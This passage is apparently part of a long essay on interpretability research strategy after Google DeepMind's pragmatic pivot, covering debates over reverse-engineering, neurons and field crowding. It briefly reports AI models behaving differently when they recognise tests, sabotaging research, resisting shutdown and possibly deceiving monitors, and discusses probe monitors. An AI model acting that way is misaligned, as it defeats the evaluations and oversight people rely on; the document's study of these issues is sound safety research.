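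The results on other tests were weaker. Suppression led to misbehaviour in one or a few of 50 opportunities to sabotage research, and it had no effect on misbehaviour in tests about financial crime. Even at its worst in the main test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without any steering (about 11% of the time). Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explained some of the model's good behaviour, but that the model had also improved. It added that the model was not necessarily scheming, since noticing a test might remind it of its principles.

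Nanda's team thinks the case shows how much researchers can do with a very partial understanding of a model. Nobody knew how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, but the work did not require that knowledge. It had only recently become possible, because earlier models hardly showed this behaviour. It also suited people with interpretability skills, because the obvious alternative, making tests more realistic, is difficult when a model can tell that another model wrote the test.

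The case is less convincing as evidence that simpler methods beat SAEs, which the team also uses it to show. The team reports that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, despite all the effort the field had put into SAEs. But in longer, more varied tests of the same model, a direction from a pair of prompts contrasting fiction with reality and an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content both stood out for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had found the SAE feature by looking for features that became more active on such tests during training. They also scaled the two kinds of direction differently and adjusted the strengths by trial and error, so the results are not a fair comparison. The case is good evidence for trying a simple method early, and SAEs did well at the task the team recommends them for, finding things nobody had thought to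 look for.

### What the team asks of other researchers

The team's recommendation is about the marginal researcher, the next person to choose what to work on given what everyone else is already doing. The team thinks this person is more likely to make a difference by working on a safety-related proxy task on a modern model than by reverse-engineering. It doesn't call reverse-engineering useless, but it wants people to judge it like any other bet, by whether it helps with real tasks.

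The Google DeepMind team's doubts about complete reverse-engineering go beyond SAEs. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Models that reason at length before answering are even harder to reverse-engineer. The team's companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform around 100 sequential steps of calculation per token, or around 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of thought. Most existing tools explain how a model produces a single token and treat everything before it as given. The team can't rule out that ambitious work will succeed with more time and investment. Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, because he thinks researchers can now understand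 most neurons directly.

The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives considerable weight to AGI arriving in two to five. Someone confident that AGI is much further away has less reason to hurry, though the team thinks frequent checks against reality would speed up long-term research as well. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours sums up the change in Nanda's view of interpretability as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

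The companion post suggests several problems to work on instead. One is finding out why a model did something alarming. If a model put a security hole in important monitoring code, its developers would need to know whether it was scheming or merely confused, and would need strong evidence to justify a drastic response. Interpretability researchers could also build monitors from probes, which need little extra compute because they reuse calculations the model has already made, or work out what a safety technique actually changed in a model. They could also use a model's internals to influence what it learns in training, although they would have to show that this works better than improving the training data.

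These projects don't require a complete explanation of a model, which the team thinks interpretability is bad at producing. But they leave out part of what made reverse-engineering attractive. An investigation into a suspicious action can begin only after someone has noticed it. The companion post concedes that this work doesn't solve the problem of a model that seems trustworthy and might be deceiving everyone. Anyone who considers that the central problem has a good reason to stay with the older aim.

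The team also thinks the field does more curiosity-driven basic science than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. Its members disagree about how much of it the field needs, but they accept that some researchers should do it. Critics think the most important discoveries come from this kind of research.

For people early in their careers, the team often recommends a compromise, which is to start in a promising setting with a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days, and then decide whether to keep or change the task. The task guides their decisions in the meantime, which helps because open exploration demands more research taste than a focused project. Newcomers who have explored several times without confirming anything interesting should consider a more focused project, where they can build the skills that make exploration productive.

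Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely, and Nanda's team admires the results. In one project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They then turned the finding into concrete tasks, such as making the model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds such tasks useful for checking a discovery at the end but is wary of focusing on them too early. Nanda's team thinks this approach works for Lindsey's group because the group has excellent taste and is among the first to examine new frontier models, which still have plenty to discover, but doesn't expect many of its own readers to be in that position.

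The advice also affects which models a beginner should study. The team prefers new and little-explored subjects, such as models that reason at length, because discoveries are easier there than in a crowded area like SAEs. It is sceptical of toy networks and very small language models, whose quirks may not occur in frontier models, and expects anyone who studies them to have an especially convincing goal and proxy task. Nanda's early work on clock arithmetic would have had to meet that higher standard. Experiments on small networks are also quick and take little compute, so a beginner who avoids them loses that advantage.

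### Objections the team answers

Readers may suspect that the team changed direction because it needed to prove its usefulness to Google. The team says Google gives it a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact as it sees fit, and that it thinks this is the best approach. Outsiders can't easily verify that. The team's better reply is that people outside AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for much the same thing. Google's needs can't explain their views. A company may still find these arguments easier to accept than others.

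The team also considers whether its advice suits only people inside AI companies, who have frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power. It admits that these are significant advantages and says it considers them when choosing its own projects, but has mostly left them out of its general advice. Simple methods may suit outsiders particularly well because they need less computing power and engineering. Outsiders can also train an open model to show a behaviour they want to study, as researchers have done with awareness of being tested. They would have more trouble repeating the team's best examples, because only people with access to Sonnet 4.5's activations could have steered it before its release, and Nanda's team found some of its strangest material in transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. Newcomers at a programme such as MATS can copy the method, but they will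 usually have to apply it to open models.

The team is least sure about whether too many people are doing ambitious reverse-engineering. Its impression is that most interpretability researchers prefer curiosity-driven basic science to a pragmatic approach. But reverse-engineering is a narrower aim than basic science, and the team says it is harder to know how many people actually pursue it rather than talk about it. The team gives no count. This is a real weakness, because advice about where the next researcher should go depends on where others already work, which can change once people start to follow the advice.

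### A year later

The team has not changed its position. In December 2026, the summary at the top of Google DeepMind's announcement contained the same argument as it had a year earlier, and Nanda was still asking applicants to his stream for pragmatic work.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction, partly because newer models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and says OpenAI has found its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than an earlier model. The incidents his team now investigates include attacks by AI on real people's computer systems. Anthropic's shift strengthens the argument for working on present-day problems, although the two teams did not arrive at the same view independently, since Lindsey had commented on a draft of the 2025 announcement.

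The same trend makes one of the recommended methods, reading what a model has written, less dependable. Nanda's team largely used this method to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. If models write down less of their reasoning, newcomers who take up this kind of investigation will more often have to look at the activations.

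## The case that the pivot draws newcomers away from basic science

In its advice, Google DeepMind assumes that basic science can do with fewer people. Several critics doubt this, and some worry especially about newcomers, who may never find out what they could have gained from basic science.

### Discoveries that nobody can plan

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote the first comment under Google DeepMind's announcement. He objected mainly to how the team chooses its projects. The team asks what would help AGI go well, what it is relatively well placed to do and what could produce benefits within about ten years. Ngo expects this kind of reasoning to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity.

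Ngo's examples are Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theory. Yet researchers have to make roughly that prediction when they write a theory of change, an account of how a project will lead to the intended benefit. Ngo also asks readers to imagine the two men considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

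These examples are selective, since we mostly forget the equally curious people who found nothing. Google DeepMind's team similarly writes that persevering with a great idea is easier than telling which ideas are great. But there are more recent cases. In Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts recalls that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another family of models. However, that discovery made AI more capable, and Ngo wants science that makes it safer.

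Another commenter pointed out to Ngo that curiosity had driven most of AI's progress until recently and so had helped create the danger. He replied that early AI researchers really were trying to understand thought, and that the field set this aside when it began to optimise scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past.

Ngo also fears that the next generation of safety researchers will give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence "before they even know what they've given up on". Many older researchers had given up on it too, but they knew what they were abandoning. He later added that he was mainly thinking of work such as forecasting, tests of dangerous abilities and frightening demonstrations, which he considers less relevant to solving alignment than pragmatic interpretability. He thinks much of this work can at best persuade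 politicians to act. A newcomer who spends a fellowship on proxy tasks and then takes a job doing the same could well be in the position Ngo describes, though he gives no evidence of how often this happens.

The team behind the announcement thanks Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, for having been right about many of its points well before the team was. Shah replied that Ngo should acknowledge that many people simply believe gradual improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. He thought nearly all progress in the world happens this way, and that monitoring what models write as they reason, or interpreting reasoning models, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure in advance that it would.

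Ngo then distinguished work with mainly political results from engineering, which tries to make models better aligned, and from science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If science in his sense succeeded, people would know beforehand that their approach would work. He counted ambitious interpretability as science. Pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering, but he thought it might drift into politics. For example, research on stopping models from behaving differently in tests could help fix them, or it could end up only as evidence to show politicians and lab leaders. Shah accepted the distinction but noted that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science.

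Ngo said he did not believe that everyone would die without a deep understanding of intelligence, and he put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He claimed that researchers have to attempt something principled if they want to be confident of doing good. He thought almost no parts of AI safety met this standard except interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems.

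Shah found this combination of views odd, because he thinks of the chance of success as an S-shaped curve. The standard formula for one is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q}}$$

where $q$ stands for how well prepared the world is. The slope of this curve is $P(1-P)$. When success is a coin toss, a small improvement in $q$ raises $P$ about 25 times as much as it would if the chance were 1%. Someone who considers the outcome uncertain should therefore expect ordinary improvements to matter. Ngo's position makes more sense if people can't tell which actions improve matters, and he did say that engineering work can easily do harm. Shah agreed that any group in AI safety has at least a 10% chance of making things worse. In his last message to Ngo he was still confused about what exactly Ngo's position was. They never settled whether gradual work reduces risk overall, or discussed how many newcomers should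 do each kind.

Ngo has had some influence on at least one newcomer, though his comment doesn't give a beginner a research programme. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), a fellow in the Iliad programme, credits conversations with Ngo and another researcher as the initial inspiration for *Slouching Towards Interpretability*. The writer set out to reconcile the idea of circuits with the way training changes a network, and came to think that defining a circuit was the hard part. A proxy task for that question would be hard to find in two weeks.

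### Bau's defence of curiosity

David Bau, who runs a university interpretability lab, had commented on a draft of the announcement. That December, a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asked for his opinion of it. His reply, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), uses the history of Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles. Bau, who would be nearly blind without his own glasses, calls this pragmatic glassmaking and is grateful for it. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to increase the magnification of the new Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where nobody had a practical reason to look, and saw moons around Jupiter.

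A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long been working on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph to mention the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The change brings him closer to Google DeepMind's team, which also wants people to explore where they have reason to expect something important. They still disagree about when to stop exploring. The team wants a test within weeks and a connection to AI safety, while Bau would pursue these questions even without a practical reason to answer them.

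Bau sorts his lab's research into three areas. The first is detecting when a model's output differs from its internal knowledge, and he expects the pragmatic turn to produce more of this work. The second, which he considers the most important and thinks the field neglects, is helping people keep understanding the world when AI does much of the thinking. This could include teaching humans things that an AI has learned and no person has known. The third is the science of thought. Better scores on safety tasks wouldn't explain what thinking, belief or meaning is, but for the first time people have a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart to inspect every calculation.

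These questions are huge, but they contain projects small enough for a student. Bau's examples include finding where a model stores a fact and editing it, and looking for representations of meaning that don't depend on any one language. Some of these would pass Google DeepMind's test for understanding. For example, researchers who claim to have found where a model stores a fact can edit it there and check whether the answer changes. Bau objects to leaving a question alone because it has no obvious use, not to checks of this kind.

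### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, agrees with the pragmatists that feedback matters but thinks the attempt to understand networks completely already provides that feedback. He argued this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared four days after the announcement and gives his own opinion, not his team's.

Gao compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each run gives a small clue, which may be misleading. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows what is happening inside the program, may notice several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects looking inside a model to help in the same way when researchers can't tell from its behaviour which of two explanations is right, for instance whether it is scheming.

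He also expects AGI to be very different from current models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, it may stop working without warning. Researchers who understand the method are more likely to know which changes would break it. Success on a proxy task can show that a method works on today's model, but it tells us much less about how long the method will keep working.

The feedback comes from tests of explanations. Gao describes one for features, in which researchers write down when a feature should be active, replace its real activations with ones simulated from that description, and check whether the model still performs well. For circuits, they can remove everything outside the proposed circuit. A common way is to replace each outside activation $a_i$ with its average over many texts:

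$$a_i(x) \rightarrow \frac{a_i(x_1) + a_i(x_2) + \dots + a_i(x_N)}{N}$$

If the model can still do the task, the circuit was probably sufficient. The choice of texts to average over matters, because an average over examples of the same task still carries information about that task, which can make an incomplete circuit appear sufficient. Gao's team averages over the whole range of training text, so its test is somewhat stricter.

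Researchers use weaker tests because every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones they can think of. Gao thinks the zero scores leave plenty of room for progress, but a sceptic could equally take them as a sign that the goal is far away.

There has been some progress on small behaviours. In 2022 a well-known paper explained how a language model picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people. The circuit had over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500, and the paper didn't cover the layers that contain the neurons. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does this by training new models with very few connections, so that they are easier to interpret from the start. Gao guesses that the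 approach will extend to existing models, but no one has shown this yet.

A newcomer could join this programme without access to a frontier model. Gao says one person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day. He hopes the work will lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and that the lessons will then help with GPT-2. Newcomers who prefer larger models could work on Anthropic's circuit tracing, which gives up some rigour to study frontier systems. Others could take a more mathematical approach, such as singular learning theory, which might explain why training produces behaviour that generalises.

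Newcomers struggle to get credit for testing circuits more rigorously. According to Gao, nobody wants to publish a circuit that has passed a harder test but looks no more impressive than earlier ones. He wants the field to value rigour more. Until it does, anyone who needs a publication has a reason to avoid this work.

Commenters disagreed about whether the goal makes sense. One pointed out that no human can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to a single question would require checking that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious rather than pragmatic if the aim is only a more reliable answer, but still liked most of the research directions Gao recommends and wanted the field to keep pursuing them.

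Another commenter thought pragmatic methods would eventually reach a limit. If developers keep adjusting a model until a warning signal disappears, the model may learn to hide the signal while the problem remains. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause. This commenter would call an agenda promising if it could produce results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. A twelve-week fellowship is too short to test such an agenda well. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, but he argues that the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

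### The trap argument

Gao's tests measure how good an explanation is. Pragmatic researchers often measure how well a method does a task, and one critic, writing in 2026, thinks this is a trap for people who use interpretability tools. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they avoid the extra effort of working with its internals. If researchers score both kinds of method on the same task, the easier one will often win.

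The critic distinguishes between learning about a model and improving some measure of it, such as how often it deceives people. A method can do well at one and badly at the other. Pragmatic interpretability tries to do both, but the critic expects the measure to take priority because improvement on it is easier to recognise as progress. Projects would then survive by beating simpler alternatives, regardless of what researchers learned from them. In the critic's view, a researcher who pursues both goals improves the measure more slowly than an engineer who ignores the model's internals, and has less freedom than a scientist who doesn't have to improve the measure. The critic thinks researchers should commit to either understanding models or improving the measure.

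The critic's example is an NLA, a tool that uses a language model to put another model's activations into words. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the tool may describe things that aren't there. So it doesn't provide the understanding a scientist would want, and it might give a false report to someone monitoring a model for safety. These faults are real, but they are weak evidence of a trap, because they don't show that anyone dropped a better explanation because it scored badly on a task.

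The Google DeepMind team argues that a proxy task can itself measure understanding, because researchers can use their explanation to make a risky prediction about the model and then test it. For example, in a MATS project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied what reasoning training teaches a model. They compared a reasoning model with the base model, which had not had this training. The large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Given that first word, the base model could continue fairly well. Venhoff and Arcuschin suspected that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to do it.

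To test this, the team let the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, with a steering vector. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Venhoff and Arcuschin thought of the test after they had the idea, and the team didn't consider it very important to show that their way of comparing models beat other ways. The trap is avoidable, since this project never had to compete with a simpler method.

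The demand for comparison with simpler methods may still affect many newcomers. Google DeepMind's team thinks interpretability's contributions to safety are mostly about methods, because facts about today's models are rarely useful in themselves. When the contribution is a method, the team considers comparison with simpler methods crucial. It says its finding that models represent whether they know about a person or thing mattered more as evidence for SAEs than for what it revealed about hallucination. The team also judges reverse-engineering by results on tasks, so many projects would face the comparison that the critic worries about.

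Recent work at Anthropic shows what such a comparison can miss. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons are useful for safety. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They needed no labels, though, and they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. They also helped show how most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge merely hid it, a result that is important for safety and that no detection score would have revealed.

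Basic science still needs tests, because it is easy to produce plausible explanations that are wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict human emotions, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, probes, SAEs and other interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against a specific alternative and report how uncertain it is. A method can pass such a test even if a simple prompt would do the same job with less effort.

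### What researchers have learned about neurons

Drawing newcomers away from basic science matters less if nobody can reverse-engineer a large model anyway. But in late 2026, research on neurons made that goal look somewhat more achievable.

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped find such examples at OpenAI, now thinks he and others misread them. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he believes this neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

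Cammarata thinks language models are similar. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are still unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure. He argues that much of the apparent mixing happens because neurons come to detect related things during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" began to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

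The 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata gives the number as a rough guide and warns against relying on it too much.

His group at Goodfire followed the essay with more careful measurements of another open model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what neurons do. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

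Tigges and colleagues also ran a test much like the one Gao proposes for features. They switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. The simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Gao's standard is that the model should perform as well as before, so the descriptions still leave out something that affects performance.

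Others have asked how far these results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each piece of text. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

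$$36 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20$$

That raised the count from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000. Even if each had a clear description, nobody could read that many for a single word and see how they work together. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate itself.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would hold up on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers particularly want warning of behaviour that nobody has seen before. The same post suggests a simple check: whether an explanation predicts what a model will do better than reading the prompt does. Even someone interested in understanding may want a cheap baseline.

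Neurons are also only part of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a model probably doesn't need to pack extra features into its neurons, but does need to compress information in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. If she is right, a model can have clean neurons and still have a tangled residual stream.

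Some researchers doubted from the start that Cammarata's essay changed much. Newsroom America reports that Potts considered it little more than a hunch, while Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety theory nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Tigges and colleagues later addressed part of Potts's complaint with their measurements. Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90% estimate, because someone can know what most parts of a machine do and still understand very little of how it works. Cammarata accepts that his findings aren't a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

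Anthropic's research on neurons also offers some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's calculation. In one open Llama model, a neuron was active for questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron was adding "John".

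Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. What a neuron added also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could understand what they contributed.

They read the neurons' contributions with the J-lens, Anthropic's tool for translating activations into words, which may miss a lot. According to the paper that introduced the lens, quoted by interpretability researcher Viswanath, it captures less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. The 1% figure also covers only concepts added at the same moment, so a neuron could still serve different functions at different times.

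None of this amounts to reverse-engineering a frontier model. In 2024, a contributor to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, noted that after splitting a large model into understandable pieces, researchers would still have to turn those pieces into an understanding of the whole. The neuron results help mainly with finding the pieces. They don't yet offer the assurance against hidden deception that made the ambitious aim attractive, because even if only 2–4% of poles were unexplained, there would be a great many places to check.

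They do make basic science easier to start, because a newcomer can study a model's own neurons without first training an SAE. Jasmine Shone did the Anthropic work in the company's Fellows programme, so at least one newcomer at a frontier lab was still doing this kind of research a year after the pivot. Shone and Dunlap published it on the same day as their tests of how useful neurons are for safety.

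## The case that concentrated influence is itself the risk

Someone can agree with Nanda's team about where interpretability should go and still worry about how many newcomers follow its advice. On this view, having so many people follow a few leaders is risky whatever direction the leaders recommend. If they are wrong, most of the field is wrong with them, and hardly anyone is working on the alternatives that might reveal the mistake.

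### The charge of deference

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made this complaint in a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement. He thanked Nanda for writing the announcement, since most people change direction quietly. Hendrycks had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and left it out of a list of unsolved safety problems he helped write in 2021. He thought the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture", citing the admiration for Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Reverse-engineering had dominated for years, and he considered the disappointing outcome entirely foreseeable.

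So many readers disagreed with Hendrycks's comment that he edited it to say he was surprised and to ask them to mark the parts they disputed. One reader replied that the criticism was fair but applied to society in general, and that heroes help motivate people. Another objected that in many fields a few people have far more impact than everyone else, and didn't want the community to stop appreciating this. The first reader then distinguished between how much a person changed history and how much credit they get for it. They suspected that fame without much impact is the more common case, because someone still gets credit for an idea whose time has come.

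Hendrycks's comment doesn't show that deference drew people to reverse-engineering, since they may simply have found it promising. He had made a longer case in May 2025, when he and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, that interpretability should get attention based on its track record, and not mainly on what Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grant-makers think of it. They listed methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a particular task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

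That is evidence of poor results, which can happen without hero worship. The article also gives another explanation for the field's popularity, that mathematically minded people like the idea of a complete, mechanistic account. Hendrycks isn't neutral, since he works on the approach the article recommends as better, representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns across many neurons.

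### How so many people came to look in one direction

Similar complaints go back at least to 2023, when Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published a series of posts criticising how interpretability researchers judged their own work. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) took up Casper's point that interpretability researchers shouldn't judge their work more generously than work in other fields. Segerie's example was a recent paper that showed how to break the safeguards of leading chatbots without explaining anything about their internals. He suspected the safety community would have been wildly enthusiastic if interpretability researchers had achieved the same thing by looking inside the models.

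Segerie taught newcomers himself and thought far too many of them were choosing interpretability. At the end of the ARENA course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. The interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into, and he saw people try hard, get rejected and lose motivation. He held himself partly responsible, saying "I have redirected too many people to it." But he also said the subject very strongly attracts anyone with a background in mathematics or machine learning, so some of the crowding would probably have occurred without any famous mentors.

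In a comment on Segerie's essay, Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with its reasoning, for much the same reason he later objected to the pivot. He called interpretability the clear best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but agreed that, on those numbers, people were probably giving it too much weight. These opinions are compatible, because the best available approach can still have too many people working on it. Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability, partly because of SAEs, but he still wanted a more varied field.

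*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traced the crowding back further. Language researchers had been studying the insides of neural networks since about 2016, and from 2018 they had their own popular workshop. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while studying image models at OpenAI, to distinguish his work from methods that highlight important pixels. Some of the researchers involved then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, and a second community grew up around their work. Many of its members came from outside machine learning because they worried about AI's dangers, and MATS became a key entry point for them.

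The two communities had little contact at first. Until mid-2023 the newer one mostly shared its findings on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, which the older one rarely followed. The newer community's popular tutorials often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so beginners missed earlier work. The older researchers complained that newcomers kept reinventing their methods. The older researchers had learned, for instance, that a badly designed probe can appear to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Méloux and colleagues were still giving a similar warning in 2025.

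Anthropic's work often set the newer community's agenda. After the company published promising results with SAEs in 2023, a flurry of follow-up work appeared, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven examples from 2024 alone. The older community had been interested in related methods since at least 2018. Incentives encouraged people to join: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Saphra and Wiegreffe also warned that the AI safety community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some of the people and money with it. Google DeepMind's team announced such a shift about a year later.

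Many people followed one company's lead, but this history doesn't show whether they did so out of deference or because the results deserved it. In the week of the pivot, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) argued that the wider field has the same problem. Its funders and researchers live and work in a handful of places, where they may mistake groupthink for truth, and research is concentrated in a few small clusters. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also provides most of MATS's funding.

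By late 2026, researchers had more approaches to choose from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes six research orientations: pragmatic interpretability, ambitious interpretability, studying how models learn, tracing the causes of their behaviour, asking models to interpret themselves, and automating the research. Only one of the survey's 27 authors lists a frontier lab as an employer. However, the concern is about how many people have chosen each orientation, which the list doesn't show.

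### Why some people should work on the less likely approach

The philosopher Philip Kitcher set out the basic argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined scientists who want to discover the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods, one more promising than the other. If each of them picks the more promising method, nobody tries the other one. But once a method has plenty of people, another person adds little, so the community may do better if some scientists use the method that everyone considers less promising.

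An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, A and B, of which at most one can work. With $n$ people working on it, each approach succeeds with probability

$$P_A(n) = 0.6\,(1 - e^{-n/30}), \qquad P_B(n) = 0.3\,(1 - e^{-n/30})$$

The 0.6 and 0.3 are the chances of success with unlimited people, so A is twice as promising as B at any size. The part in brackets grows quickly at first and then levels off. Since A and B can't both work, the field's overall chance is the sum of the two:

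$$P = P_A(n) + P_B(100 - n)$$

If all 100 people work on A, the chance of success is 0.58. If 60 work on A and 40 on B, it is 0.74, which is about as high as it can go. The field does much better when those 40 people choose an approach that they know is probably wrong.

More surprisingly, Kitcher argued that selfish motives can help. Suppose the researchers want credit, and everyone on the winning approach has an equal chance of getting it. Each person on A then has a $P_A(n)/n$ chance of credit, which falls as A becomes crowded, so some people will prefer the smaller group. In the invented example, they would settle at about 78 on A and 22 on B, for an overall chance of success of 0.71, which is higher than if selfless researchers all chose the likelier approach.

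This correction may not work well for newcomers to interpretability, because it depends on people being able to wait for the credit that comes with being right. A fellow needs a reference within months and perhaps a grant soon afterwards, and funders have tended to prefer established directions.

### How sound advice can overshoot

Now suppose the same invented field starts with 20 people on A and 80 on B. Its chance of success is 0.57, and far too few people are working on A, the better approach. Moving one person from B to A would raise that chance by almost one percentage point. Someone respected correctly announces that the next researcher should work on A.

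| People on A | People on B | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.58 |

If 40 people follow the advice, the field reaches its best split. If all 80 do, the field ends up almost exactly as unbalanced as it started, but in the opposite direction. The advice is right for the first 40 people to move and wrong for the next 40, but all 80 hear the same advice. They can all reason well and still overshoot if nobody tracks how many have already moved.

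Google DeepMind's recommendation has this form, since it concerns the next researcher and the team admits that it can't easily tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The team expects the advice to expire and looks forward to a time when it no longer considers the pragmatic approach neglected, but it doesn't say how anyone would recognise that time. It also tells readers that they know their own situation better than it does. That is a reasonable safeguard for experienced researchers, but it helps less when a beginner has 12 hours to choose a problem and little experience to judge by.

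In practice people don't all move at once, and those who choose later can see what others have been publishing, which should limit the overshoot. But papers appear months after their authors chose the topic, and fellows in a cohort all choose at about the same time. Training programmes can track how many people work on each topic better than individuals can, and MATS has used this advantage to reduce interpretability's share of its places.

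### When shared results mislead a group

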